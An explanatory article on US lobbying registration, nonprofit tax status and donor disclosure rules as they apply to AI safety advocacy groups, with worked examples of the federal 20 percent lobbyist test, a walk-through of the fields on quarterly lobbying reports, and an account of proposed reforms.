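# Lobbying registration and donor disclosure rules for AI safety groups in the United States

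## Lobbying, nonprofit types and the public records that cover them

Lobbying is the attempt to influence public officials' decisions, usually by people paid to do it. It is legal in the United States, where governments regulate it mainly by requiring lobbyists and their employers to file public reports. The main federal statute is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), which Congress amended in 2007. California regulates lobbying under its Political Reform Act, which also covers campaign finance and conflicts of interest. Most organisations that lobby for AI safety laws are nonprofits, so they also file annual returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

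AI safety laws aim to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI systems. A leading example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, mandates reports of serious incidents, and protects employee whistleblowers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

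### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Direct lobbying means contacting officials or their staff, for instance by meeting with a senator or writing to an agency. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact them. One campaign often includes both. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), the advocacy group Encode registered lobbyists in Utah in the months before a legislator introduced an AI safety bill there. Encode also commissioned a poll on the bill and used the results in a mass texting campaign that encouraged voters to press their representatives to support it. The lobbyists' talks with legislators were direct lobbying, and the texts were grassroots lobbying.

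Federal lobbying reports cover direct lobbying and the work behind it, but mostly leave out appeals to the public. For example, Encode and several allies gathered more than 3,800 signatures on a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts not to cosponsor a bill banning state AI laws. Such a petition can put pressure on a member of Congress while adding little or nothing to anyone's federal lobbying total.

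### Charities, social welfare groups and trade associations

Section 501(c) of the federal tax code exempts many kinds of organisation from income tax, and how much a group may lobby depends on which paragraph covers it.

A 501(c)(3) group is a charity in the broad sense, which includes research institutes and schools. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the group may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose political candidates.

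A 501(c)(4) group, or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group that has since closed, told its donors that their gifts were not deductible but that 501(c)(4) status "enables us to have a bigger influence on policy".

A 501(c)(6) group is a trade association or chamber of commerce that promotes the shared interests of its members, typically dues-paying companies. It too may lobby freely. The Assembly committee listed only business groups as opponents of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Companies do not always agree with such associations. Anthropic, which develops frontier AI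 models, supported the bill.

Many organisations come in pairs, so that tax-deductible donations can fund research and education while other money funds lobbying. The AI Alliance, an industry body, consists of a 501(c)(6) association that charges membership fees and a 501(c)(3) that does not. The Center for AI Safety's *Help us mitigate AI risks* identifies the center as a 501(c)(3), and the center's lobbying sister is a separate 501(c)(4). A reader who looks up only one of the two organisations in a pair can miss most of the money. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc* shows 2024 revenue of $14.6 million for a charity whose sister organisation does the lobbying.

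### The main safety groups

Six groups recur in the filings. Three of them present AI largely as a matter of national policy and security:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for American leadership in AI and for protection against AI-related national security threats. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives its status as 501(c)(4).
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seeks federal rules for AI that cover present harms as well as emerging risks. Former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* likewise gives its status as 501(c)(4).
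- The American Security Fund works on AI safety and biosecurity. American Security Foundation's *Organization Overviews* lists the Fund as a 501(c)(4) and the Foundation as its 501(c)(3) sister, and the tax data in Intellispect's *American Security Fund* agree about the Fund.

The other three sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes the bill and works with the legislator who carries it.

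- Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, campaigns for AI laws in Congress and in several states.
- The Secure AI Project, under Nick Beckstead, promotes legal duties for large AI developers to publish safety plans, along with protection for whistleblowers.
- Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that also works on guaranteed income and corporate concentration, so a lobbying total for it would cover much besides AI.

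The tax status of these three takes more checking. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a digest of lobbying filings, and *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, both describe Encode as a 501(c)(4). A donation reported by the Washington Examiner is better evidence. It found that Encode gave $10,000 to a Utah state representative's campaign, which a 501(c)(3) may not do.

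Civic Intelligence's *Secure AI Project* reproduces the data from the Secure AI Project's 2024 tax return and lists the group as a 501(c)(4). Oddly, the return includes a completed Schedule A, the form charities use to show that they have public support. But the box for the type of organisation points to a 501(c) group other than a charity, and that is the entry to go by.

Economic Security California Action is probably a 501(c)(4), though this is inferred from the status of a related group. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action* links it to a national group of that name. Economic Security Project Action's *Lobbying Registration*, which took effect in 2020, describes the national group as a 501(c)(4) and covers it "and its Affiliates".

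Inconsistent names make the records harder to search. The Assembly committee called Encode by an older name, Encode Justice, and its federal filings use Encode AI Corporation. In a press release on SB 53, Encode (2025) called its co-sponsor Economic Security California Action "Economic Security Action California". Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) misnames another co-sponsor as the "Safe AI Project".

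### Which records exist, and what each one covers

Lobbying law mainly requires disclosure of who is paid to lobby and on what issues. Tax and election law determine whether donors' names become public. Lobbying records usually name the client but not its funders. For example, Neil Hill Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy, filed a federal registration as the registrant (the party that reports) and listed ARI as its client (the party it lobbies for). The form does not require a list of ARI's funders.

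The LDA requires registrants to name donors in one narrow case. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, a registrant must name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. This requirement does not cover a large donor that takes no part in that work.

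The table sets out the five kinds of record that a group or its funders may leave.

| Record | Trigger | Who files | Are donors named? | How soon is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying reports | Paid lobbying of federal officials above a threshold (for in-house lobbyists, more than $16,000 in expected expenses a quarter) | The lobbying firm, or the group itself if it has its own lobbyists | Rarely: only organisations that both pay and help to run the lobbying | About three weeks after each quarter |
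| California lobbying reports | Mainly, employing a lobbyist or hiring a lobbying firm to influence state decisions | The group, its lobbyists and any firm it hires | Generally no | About a month after each quarter |
| Form 990 | Tax-exempt status; small groups file shorter versions | The nonprofit | Not publicly, for 501(c)(3) charities other than private foundations and for 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) groups | Due four and a half months after the financial year ends, or six months later with an extension |
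| Form 990-PF | Status as a private foundation, typically a charity that one family or company funds | The foundation | Yes: the foundation's own large contributors, and also the recipient of each grant | Same timetable as Form 990 |
| Federal election-spending reports | Spending to elect or defeat candidates for federal office | The political committee, or the group that buys the advertising | A super PAC must name those who give more than $200 in a year; a nonprofit that buys its own advertisements names only some donors | Within a day or two for large advertising purchases near an election; monthly, quarterly or half-yearly for most donor lists |

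A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it acts independently of candidates. Election reports go to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) only for federal races, so Utah's campaign rules cover Encode's $10,000 gift in that state.

Tax returns are the slowest of these records to appear. The Secure AI Project filed its 2024 return on 14 November 2025, so money it received in January 2024 would have appeared in public records about 22 months later, and only as part of a single revenue figure of $195,025. The return includes Schedule B, which lists large contributors, but every field in it, including the amounts, is marked "RESTRICTED" in the public data.

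Groups can publish more than the law requires. ARI lists organisations and individuals who support it, including Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving. Encode's *Donate* names several foundations and rules out money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies. The Washington Examiner reported that the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Neither ARI's list nor Encode's gives amounts, and no regulator checks that such lists are complete.

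### Following a gift of $100,000

Suppose an individual gives $100,000 in January 2026 to a 501(c)(4) group that already has registered lobbyists in Washington and Sacramento. The donor attaches no conditions and takes no part in the work. By the end of March, the group has spent $20,000 preparing for and holding a meeting with a senator about a federal AI bill, $50,000 on lobbyists for a California bill, and $30,000 on an advertisement.

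The group adds the $20,000 to its other federal lobbying costs and reports one total in its federal report for the first quarter, due on 20 April. The report names the lobbyists, describes the issues and shows that they lobbied the Senate. It does not have to identify the senator, and it does not list the donor.

The group includes the $50,000 in its California report, due at the end of April. The report shows what the group paid its lobbyists and which bill they worked on, but again omits the donor.

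The advertisement could end up in any of several places, depending on its message:

- If it asks viewers to telephone their senators about the federal bill, it is grassroots lobbying, and under the LDA's own definition the group leaves the cost out of its federal report. (A group that chooses to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying counts it.)
- If it asks Californians to press their legislators about the state bill, the cost belongs in the California report.
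- If it urges people to vote against a member of Congress, it is election spending, and the group reports it to the FEC. Because the donor did not give the money for that purpose, the group would ordinarily not have to name the donor.
- If it merely promotes a view of AI and asks for nothing from officials or voters, no lobbying or election report need mention it.

Groups can spend substantial amounts on this last kind of advertising. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated that Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) on the industry's side, spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that collected supporters' contact details. The figure came from Google and Meta's advertising data, not from a government filing.

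The group could also give the $30,000 to a super PAC and let the PAC buy the advertisement. The PAC would then have to name the group as its donor, but not the people who funded the group. Both sides of the AI debate have organisations that could do this. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) that favours stronger AI oversight and has ties to three PACs. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, need not disclose its donors, though the PAC must. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected that Public First Action used a 501(c)(4) to obscure its funding, and argued that campaign money needs the same openness that safety advocates want from AI developers.

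The whole $100,000 also counts towards the revenue on the group's Form 990 for 2026, which is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension. The public copy omits the donor's name.

The gift would be easier to trace if it came from an institution. A private foundation is an unlikely source, because tax law penalises foundations that pay for lobbying. If a foundation paid for the group's research instead, its Form 990-PF would list the group's name and the amount of the grant. Some funders publish their grants without waiting for a tax return. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*, for example, records $3 million over two years for ARI. An individual who gives directly to a 501(c)(4) files no comparable public return.

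## When a group must register as a federal lobbying organisation

A group must register under the LDA only if it employs at least one person who meets the legal definition of a lobbyist and spends more than a set amount on lobbying. The definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who receive the filings, interpret those definitions in the Clerk of the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2008), which does not have the force of law. They last revised it on 28 February 2025. In late November 2026, the Senate Office of Public Records still listed the guidance with the 2025 thresholds, and the Clerk of the U.S. House's *Notices and Announcements* listed no newer edition.

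### The test, step by step

The test has four parts, and a group must meet all of them:

1. Someone receives money or other compensation to work for the group.
2. That person makes more than one lobbying contact on the group's behalf.
3. The same person spends at least 20 percent of their working time for the group on lobbying activities over any three-month period.
4. The group's total lobbying expenses come to more than $16,000 in a calendar quarter, or the group expects them to. For a lobbying firm, the test is instead whether it earns more than $3,500 in the quarter from lobbying for that client.

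The third part of the statute's definition of a lobbyist exempts only people who spend less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying, so someone at exactly 20 percent who meets the other parts is a lobbyist. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*, a factsheet for nonprofits, gives the threshold as "more than 20%", which would leave that person out.

The sums in the fourth part rise with inflation every four years. They were $14,000 and $3,000 until January 2025, and the next adjustment is due in January 2029. They rarely determine whether a group must register. Inside Political Law, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the pay of anyone who lobbies for a fifth of their time will almost always exceed them. The exceptions are mostly small organisations, and several AI safety groups are small.

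A lobbying contact can be oral, written or electronic. It must concern federal legislation, a federal rule, policy or programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Two telephone calls to two officials on the same day count as two contacts. A call that is interrupted and resumes later may count as only one, but the Clerk of the U.S. House presumes that discussions with the same official on different days are separate contacts. The second contact can come in a later quarter than the first.

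### Which officials count

In Congress, nearly everyone a group is likely to meet is a covered official, including members, their personal staff, committee staff and leadership staff. The much shorter executive branch list consists of the president and vice president, staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees on the top five federal pay levels, generals and admirals, and political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs.

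Most career civil servants, including senior ones, are not on the list. A safety group makes a lobbying contact if it discusses an AI testing policy with an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but usually not if it has the same conversation with a career scientist at the Department of Commerce. A government website called PLUM helps groups check who holds a covered post, according to Mondaq's *OPM's New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting*. A group can also ask the official, whose office must answer.

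A 501(c)(3) charity can make the 501(h) election, which has the IRS judge its lobbying by how much it spends. It may then use the tax code's narrower list of executive officials when it applies the LDA test, though contacts with Congress still count as usual. Alliance for Justice notes that using the narrower list can keep an employee below the 20 percent threshold, so that the charity doesn't have to register.

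### When research counts

The 20 percent includes time spent in meetings, planning, coordinating with other lobbyists, and doing any research that staff intend, at the time they do it, to use in lobbying contacts. Writing a two-page summary of a bill for a meeting with a senator therefore counts as lobbying activity, but studying the same bill for an academic article does not, even if a colleague later takes the article to the Senate.

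Intentions are hard to check from outside, and a think tank may write a report with several uses in mind. The Clerk of the U.S. House looks at timing. Monitoring a bill counts as lobbying activity if the group is contemplating future lobbying contacts at the time. Reporting to the board on a campaign that has ended probably doesn't count, unless the group uses the report to plan its next campaign.

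### The 45-day deadline

A group must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one lobbying contact or of an employee making a second contact, whichever comes first. In both cases, the person must also meet the 20 percent test.

The guidance illustrates this with an employee who contacts a congressman on 1 June, expects to do so only once, and spends 25 percent of her time on the issue. Her employer does not have to register. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up, and she contacts the congressman again on the 5th. She becomes a lobbyist that day, and her employer's 45 days to register begin. If a group already employs a lobbyist but expected to spend less than $16,000 on lobbying, its duty to register arises as soon as it has reason to expect a higher total.

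Once registered, a group must keep filing quarterly reports until it formally ends the registration, even in quarters when its activity would not have required it to register.

### Outside firms and paired organisations

If a group has no lobbyist on staff and lobbies only through an outside firm, only the firm has to register.

For the firm's employees, the 20 percent test measures lobbying as a share of the time they spend on that client, rather than all their working time. A full-time in-house employee works about 520 hours in three months and can lobby for 103 of them without becoming a lobbyist. A consultant who gives the same group 40 hours of work reaches the threshold after eight hours of lobbying.

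Under the guidance, a parent organisation and a legally separate subsidiary each apply the test to their own lobbying, and the same should hold for a charity and its sister 501(c)(4). Shared staff complicate this. Suppose someone spends four and a half days a week on research for the charity and half a day lobbying for the 501(c)(4). Lobbying is 10 percent of that person's week but 100 percent of their time for the 501(c)(4). If both organisations employ the person, the 501(c)(4) has a lobbyist. If the charity is the only real employer, the answer is less clear. The guidance allows a parent that controls a shared lobbyist's work to register as the employer, but that passage concerns corporate subsidiaries.

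### A worked example

Suppose a 501(c)(4) group has two employees who work on federal AI policy. The policy director earns $40,000 a quarter, meets regularly with Senate staff, and spends 25 percent of working time on lobbying activities. The analyst earns $25,000 a quarter and spends 30 percent of working time preparing material for the director's meetings, but never communicates with an official.

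The director is a lobbyist. The analyst makes no contacts and so is not a lobbyist, but the analyst's time still counts towards the group's expenses. The table shows how the outcome changes with different facts. Its figures include only pay unless otherwise noted.

| Facts in the quarter | Lobbying expenses | Who is a lobbyist? | Must the group register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director at 25 percent, analyst at 30 percent with no contacts | $10,000 + $7,500 = $17,500 | The director | Yes |
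| Director drops to 18 percent | $7,200 + $7,500 = $14,700 | Nobody | No |
| Director at 18 percent, and the group pays a contractor $50,000 for research to use in its meetings | $64,700 | Nobody | No |
| Director at 18 percent, and the analyst speaks for the group at two Senate meetings | $14,700 | The analyst | No, because expenses are below $16,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 in travel and office costs for the lobbying | $16,700 | The analyst | Yes |

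As the third row shows, a group with nobody who meets the definition of a lobbyist need not register, whatever it spends. The Clerk of the U.S. House gives a similar example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One lobbies officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying activities, and the other spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither meets the definition, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

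A group can therefore stay off the register by dividing its work so that several people each make a few contacts and others do the preparation. It may also divide its work this way without trying to avoid registration. In a small policy group, a director who also raises money, manages staff and speaks to the press could easily spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying.

### What falls outside the test

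The statute lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. The table covers those that matter most to AI safety groups. It also includes volunteering, state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, which fall outside the test mainly because of how the law defines lobbyists and lobbying.

| Activity | Usual treatment | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements or mass emails that urge the public to contact Congress | Not lobbying activity | Staff also use the campaign plan for direct lobbying, in which case the cost of the plan counts but the cost of the advertising does not |
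| Testimony at a congressional hearing, or a written statement for its record | Not a contact | A private meeting with committee staff about the same bill |
| A written comment on a proposed federal rule | Not a contact | A separate call to a covered official about the rule |
| A published report, opinion article or broadcast interview | Not a contact | The group writes the material for use in meetings with officials |
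| A written answer to an official's request for specific information | Not a contact | The group answers by telephone, or adds arguments that the official did not ask for |
| A volunteer's meeting with a senator | The volunteer is not a lobbyist | The group compensates the volunteer, or a paid employee joins in |
| Lobbying on a state bill | Not federal lobbying | Staff intend the same material for use with federal officials |

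The LDA does not cover an employee's lobbying for an AI safety bill in Sacramento, though California has its own registration thresholds. If the same employee asks a member of Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, that is a federal lobbying contact.

Under the guidance, time spent on exempt communications still counts towards the 20 percent if they support a lobbying contact. For example, a request for a meeting is not itself a contact, but the time it takes counts if the meeting is for lobbying. Alliance for Justice is more lenient and leaves testimony and comments on rules out of the 20 percent altogether. For a group close to the threshold, the guidance is safer to follow. Under it, if staff prepare testimony and plan to reuse it in private meetings, at least some of those hours probably count.

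#### Open letters and social media

An open letter that a group publishes on its website or in a newspaper falls under the exception for material available to the public. People who sign it without pay are not lobbyists. It is less clear whether the exception applies when the group's paid staff also email the published letter to Senate offices. The exception depends on whether the material is public, which favours the group. But an email from a paid advocate to a named official about a bill looks like a lobbying contact, and a cautious group would count it. It would also count a petition if paid staff deliver it to a member's office and ask for a vote.

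Social media raises a similar problem. In compliance slides from April, the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for corporate lobbying and public affairs staff, said that direct lobbying includes emails, direct messages, texts and posts that tag an official, while ordinary posts on sites such as X and Instagram are grassroots lobbying. Alliance for Justice lists "social networking" among activities that are not lobbying contacts, with no exception for tagging. The statute mentions neither social networking nor tagging. A direct message to a senator is clearly a communication to a covered official. A public post that tags the senator is also available to everyone, so the group could reasonably claim the exception for public material.

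#### Briefings

Safety groups often brief congressional staff on technical subjects, such as how developers test models for dangerous abilities. The statute does not exempt a briefing just because it is educational. A briefing is a lobbying contact if it concerns legislation or policy as the statute defines them, and a group that discusses AI testing with a committee drafting an AI testing bill will almost inevitably touch on the bill.

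It is less clear whether a purely factual exchange counts as a lobbying contact. The guidance exempts a lobbyist's routine information-gathering questions if there is no attempt to influence the official, which depends partly on who is asking and their relationship with the official. In its example, a former chief of staff telephones her old boss, a member of Congress, to ask about the status of a bill that affects her client. Even if she asks nothing else, her client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member. By the same reasoning, a neutral briefing from a group that is campaigning for a bill looks more like lobbying than the same briefing from a university. Even if the briefing is not a lobbying contact, the time spent on it counts as lobbying activity when it helps prepare for a later request.

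#### Fellowships in Congress

Some fellowships place specialists in congressional offices while an outside organisation pays them. The statute's covered officials include anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee. A fellow who does a staff member's job is therefore a covered official, and lobbying that fellow counts as a lobbying contact, just as lobbying permanent staff does.

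It is less clear whether the fellow can also be a lobbyist. The law exempts communications by public officials acting in their official capacity, but its definition of a public official covers employees without mentioning people who function as employees. Read literally, the definition may exclude a fellow on an outside payroll. This should not matter in most cases, because a fellow who advises a senator does so for the senator's office, not on behalf of the organisation that pays the stipend. But if the organisation directed the fellow to promote its bill, the fellow could be making lobbying contacts for a client and would almost certainly exceed the 20 percent threshold for time spent lobbying.

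### Criticism of the 20 percent rule

Critics argue that the rule lets influential people avoid registering. A full-time employee can lobby for nearly one day a week, and nobody routinely checks the employee's estimate of that time. James Hickey, then president of the lobbyists' professional association, said in the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016) that "anybody who lobbies should register", whatever share of their time it takes. He was giving his personal view, not the association's.

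The best-known case is Thomas Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader who became a policy adviser at the law firm Alston and Bird. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern by comparing the lobbying revenue of firms before and after they hired former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who did not register.

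Firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent at the time an unregistered recruit with congressional experience joined. Unregistered recruits without that experience had no comparable effect, which suggests that extra staff alone did not explain the rise. The gain was about as large as that from a registered lobbyist of median skill. If the unregistered recruits were obeying the rule, they achieved this while spending less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. The study concluded that either these people were exceptionally productive or many were breaking the rule.

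A third possibility is that a famous name attracts clients, and other people then lobby for them. Revenue shows that someone is valuable to a firm, but not what work that person does. The effect is also modest across the industry. Unregistered former officials accounted for an estimated 5 percent of revenue growth at the firms in the study. A summary of the research by CAGE (2023), an economics research centre at the University of Warwick, reports that firms with such recruits ended the period with about twice the revenue of firms without them, but that the recruits explained only about 7 percent of the gap.

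Another approach is to count people. Slides on American University's website, also titled *Shadow Lobbyists*, describe a random sample of 367 people from a commercial directory of lobbyists in 2012. The researchers classed 285 of them as lobbyists based on their work, and 34 percent of those had not registered. This suggests that the register leaves out a large part of the profession. It does not mean that a third of lobbyists were breaking the law, because many may have stayed below the 20 percent threshold or made no contacts.

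Neither study contains much about AI safety groups in particular. d'Este and colleagues studied lobbying firms and suggested that unregistered lobbying also takes place among in-house staff and at think tanks, where most safety advocates work. GAO audits a sample of the reports that lobbyists file, but the law does not require it to look for organisations that should have registered and did not.

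### The failed attempt to cover grassroots campaigns

Congress came close to widening the law in 2007. Section 220 of a Senate ethics bill would have required disclosure of paid grassroots lobbying. *Misinformation Campaign Defeats Grassroots Lobbying Disclosure in Senate* (Madia, 2007) explained that the sponsors meant organisations that already had to register to report their grassroots lobbying if they spent more than $25,000 on it in a quarter. A firm that received more than $25,000 in a quarter to run such campaigns for others would also have had to register and report. For example, a registered AI group that spent $30,000 in a quarter on advertisements asking viewers to telephone their senators would have had to report that spending.

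Supporters wanted the rule to expose campaigns that hide their backers. Senator John McCain had proposed a similar rule in 2005, after a Senate investigation found lobbyists using a sham think tank and fake Christian grassroots groups to conceal their clients. Supporters also argued that the rule would be fair to nonprofits, because charities already reported grassroots lobbying to the IRS while private companies and their lobbyists did not.

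The ACLU (2007), a civil liberties organisation, objected that section 220 would discourage protected speech. It argued that lobbying has the highest constitutional protection, that the government had little evidence of corruption to justify the burden, and that some small groups would stay silent rather than register. It also feared that an alert to its own activists could count as paid lobbying if 500 or more of them were not dues-paying members. Madia, who worked for the pro-disclosure group OMB Watch, called much of the opposition misinformed but acknowledged that the drafting was confusing. The Congressional Research Service had read identical language in an earlier bill as requiring even groups with low lobbying expenses to register.

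On 18 January 2007 the Senate voted 55–43 to remove section 220, with McCain in favour. It then passed the rest of the bill 96–2, according to a senator's archived voting record, *My Vote Record*. The amendments enacted that year introduced quarterly reporting and shortened the period for the 20 percent test from six months to three, but did not cover grassroots lobbying.

### Current proposals

The bill most relevant to registration is the *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), which Representative Delia Ramirez and three colleagues introduced in the House on 22 January 2026. It went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would lower the time threshold from 20 percent to 10 percent. It would also treat a paid adviser as having made a contact if the adviser helps prepare it, has the authority to direct or substantially influence it, and knows that it took place. The Office of Congresswoman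 Delia C. Ramirez (2026) presented the bill as a way to stop "shadow lobbying" and listed Public Citizen and End Citizens United as supporters.

Under this bill, the director in the worked example, who spends 18 percent of their time on lobbying, would become a lobbyist. The group would still not have to register based on pay alone, because the bill keeps the $16,000 threshold and the two employees' lobbying time costs $14,700. With the $50,000 research contract, it would have to register. The analyst would probably still not be a lobbyist, because preparing papers for the director's meetings is not the same as directing those meetings.

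In 2018, the compliance firm State and Federal Communications described two proposals from that year that went further. Senator Michael Bennet and Representative John Sarbanes proposed to abolish the 20 percent test and require registration after more than one contact in two years. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed to count as a lobbyist anyone an employer pays to make a single contact, or to do lobbying work without making any. Her definition would have made the analyst a lobbyist as well.

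Several other recent bills amend the LDA but deal with foreign influence. S. 865 (2025) would require registrants to state on the registration form whether they are using an exemption from the separate law on foreign agents, but it would not change who has to register. The Senate passed it on 16 December 2025, and Plural's bill-tracking page *Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act* (2025) shows it waiting in the House from the following day. Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025) describes another bill, the FRONT Act, that would amend the foreign agents law itself to cover some nonprofits.

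The free-speech objection raised against section 220 in 2007 is weaker against a lower time threshold. That dispute was about messages to the public, whereas the 20 percent rule concerns paid people who deal directly with officials and whose colleagues above the threshold already register. The ACLU's broader argument, that any burden on petitioning the government needs strong justification, would still apply.

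The paperwork objection has some evidence against it. In GAO's latest audit, 85 of the 95 lobbyists asked about the quarterly reports said that complying was very easy or somewhat easy. But GAO surveyed only lobbyists who already file, so this is weak evidence about a three-person nonprofit registering for the first time. Such a group would need to estimate its lobbying expenses each quarter, though if Congress abolished the 20 percent test, it would no longer have to track each employee's hours to find out whether it had a lobbyist.

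## What federal lobbying reports say and how their dollar totals are calculated

Every registrant files an LD-2, the quarterly activity report, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A lobbying firm files a separate LD-2 for each client, while an organisation with its own lobbyists files one covering all its lobbying. A registrant that did no lobbying that quarter ticks a box for no activity. The House and Senate put the reports online, where anyone can search them.

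### The fields on the form

The table follows the layout of the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), an LD-2 that the firm Allegiance Strategies signed in April 2026 for its client, the American Security Fund.

| Field | What the filer enters | What a reader should know |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | The names of both | They are the same for a group that reports on its own lobbyists |
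| Income or expenses | A firm enters its income from the client; an organisation enters its own expenses and ticks a method of counting them | One rounded figure covers the whole quarter |
| General issue code | A three-letter code, such as SCI for science and technology | Each code gets its own page |
| Specific issues | A description in the filer's own words, with bill numbers | The level of detail varies widely |
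| Chambers and agencies | The House, the Senate and any federal agencies contacted | Filers pick from a fixed list |
| Lobbyists | Everyone who acted as a lobbyist under that issue code | Past government jobs appear only when a lobbyist is new to the client |
| Foreign interests | Any listed foreign entity's interest in the issues | Usually blank for domestic nonprofits |
| Updates | Changes to lobbyists, issues, foreign entities and affiliated organisations | A blank means no change since earlier filings |
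| Convictions | Lobbyists' convictions for offenses such as bribery, fraud or tax evasion | Once a conviction is on file, every later report that lists the lobbyist must repeat it |

The issue codes are broad. The American Security Fund's lobbyists file their AI work under SCI, but another group could reasonably file a bill on military AI under defence. Searching the descriptions for keywords therefore finds more AI lobbying than searching by code.

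Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Lobbying disclosure forms work well for a headcount like this, but they don't show how much of each person's work concerned AI, so someone who raised it in a single meeting counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen also counted lobbyist-client pairs, because companies and nonprofits often hire the same lobbyists.

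#### Specific issues and bill numbers

The description of specific issues is usually the most informative part of a report. If the lobbying concerned a bill, the filer must give its number, but the Clerk of the U.S. House considers a number alone inadequate because a long bill can contain many unrelated provisions and the public should be able to understand the entry without looking anything up. The guidance's model entry, for a client interested in one part of a defence spending bill, gives the bill's number and name, the relevant title, and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration".

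Real entries are often vaguer. One in ProPublica's lobbying database reads, in full, "Issues related to mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence." A reader can guess the client's outlook from this, but not which bill the lobbyists discussed or what they wanted Congress to do.

#### Who appears as a lobbyist

An LD-2 lists only people who meet the legal definition of a lobbyist. They appear under each issue on which they did any lobbying work that quarter, even if they contacted nobody. People below the 20 percent threshold do not appear, however senior they are.

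The guidance gives the example of a defence contractor whose chief executive flies to Washington to meet a Pentagon official but spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist. The company's reported lobbying expenses include the cost of the flight, a share of his salary and the pay of the research assistant who wrote his talking points, but the report names neither person. The same would apply to the head of an AI company or safety group who meets senators a few times a year.

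An organisation also leaves out of its report the lobbyists at any outside firm it hires. The firm lists them on its own report, so a reader needs both reports to see everyone lobbying for the organisation.

A registrant must disclose any covered government post a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, but only when it first lists that lobbyist for a client. If later reports list no such post, that does not mean the lobbyist never worked in government.

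### What filers do not have to disclose

Filers may say in their description of an issue whether the client supports or opposes a bill, but they do not have to. Suppose a safety group lobbies for the Chip Security Act, which concerns exports of advanced AI chips, and a chipmaker lobbies against it. Both could describe the issue in the same words and report lobbying the House and the Senate. A reader would have to learn their positions from press releases, letters or testimony.

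Filers also do not have to name the officials they met or say how many meetings they held and when. An entry of "Senate" could mean one phone call to a junior aide or weekly meetings with a committee chair.

Federal lobbying reports don't divide the money between issues. If a company reports $200,000 and has separate pages for AI, tax and immigration, the form doesn't show how much it spent on AI. Adding up the totals of every organisation that mentions AI gives their combined spending on all lobbying, which can be far more than they spent lobbying on AI.

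Donors are absent too, apart from the few that count as affiliated organisations.

### The half-yearly contribution report

Registrants also file an LD-203 by 30 July and 30 January. Each of their listed lobbyists files a separate one, even if they made no contributions, because filers must certify on the form that they have read the congressional gift and travel rules and have not knowingly broken them.

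The main part lists contributions to federal candidates, officeholders, leadership PACs (committees that politicians use to support other candidates) and party committees, if they total at least $200 per recipient over the six months. Filers also report payments for events that honour officials, and certain payments to organisations that officials control or that bear their names. An AI group that gives a senator an award at its annual dinner has to report the cost of the dinner, but it ordinarily does not have to if the senator only gives a speech.

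The LD-203 covers money that lobbyists and their employers give, so it contains nothing about a group's own donors. It also leaves out gifts to state candidates, such as Encode's $10,000 in Utah, and its list of items to report does not include contributions to super PACs.

### What goes into the total

Lobbying firms report the income they earned from a client for lobbying, including any expenses they charged back, even if the client has not yet paid. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports what the lobbying cost it:

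- pay and benefits for the time that any employee spent on lobbying activities
- a share of rent and other overheads
- travel
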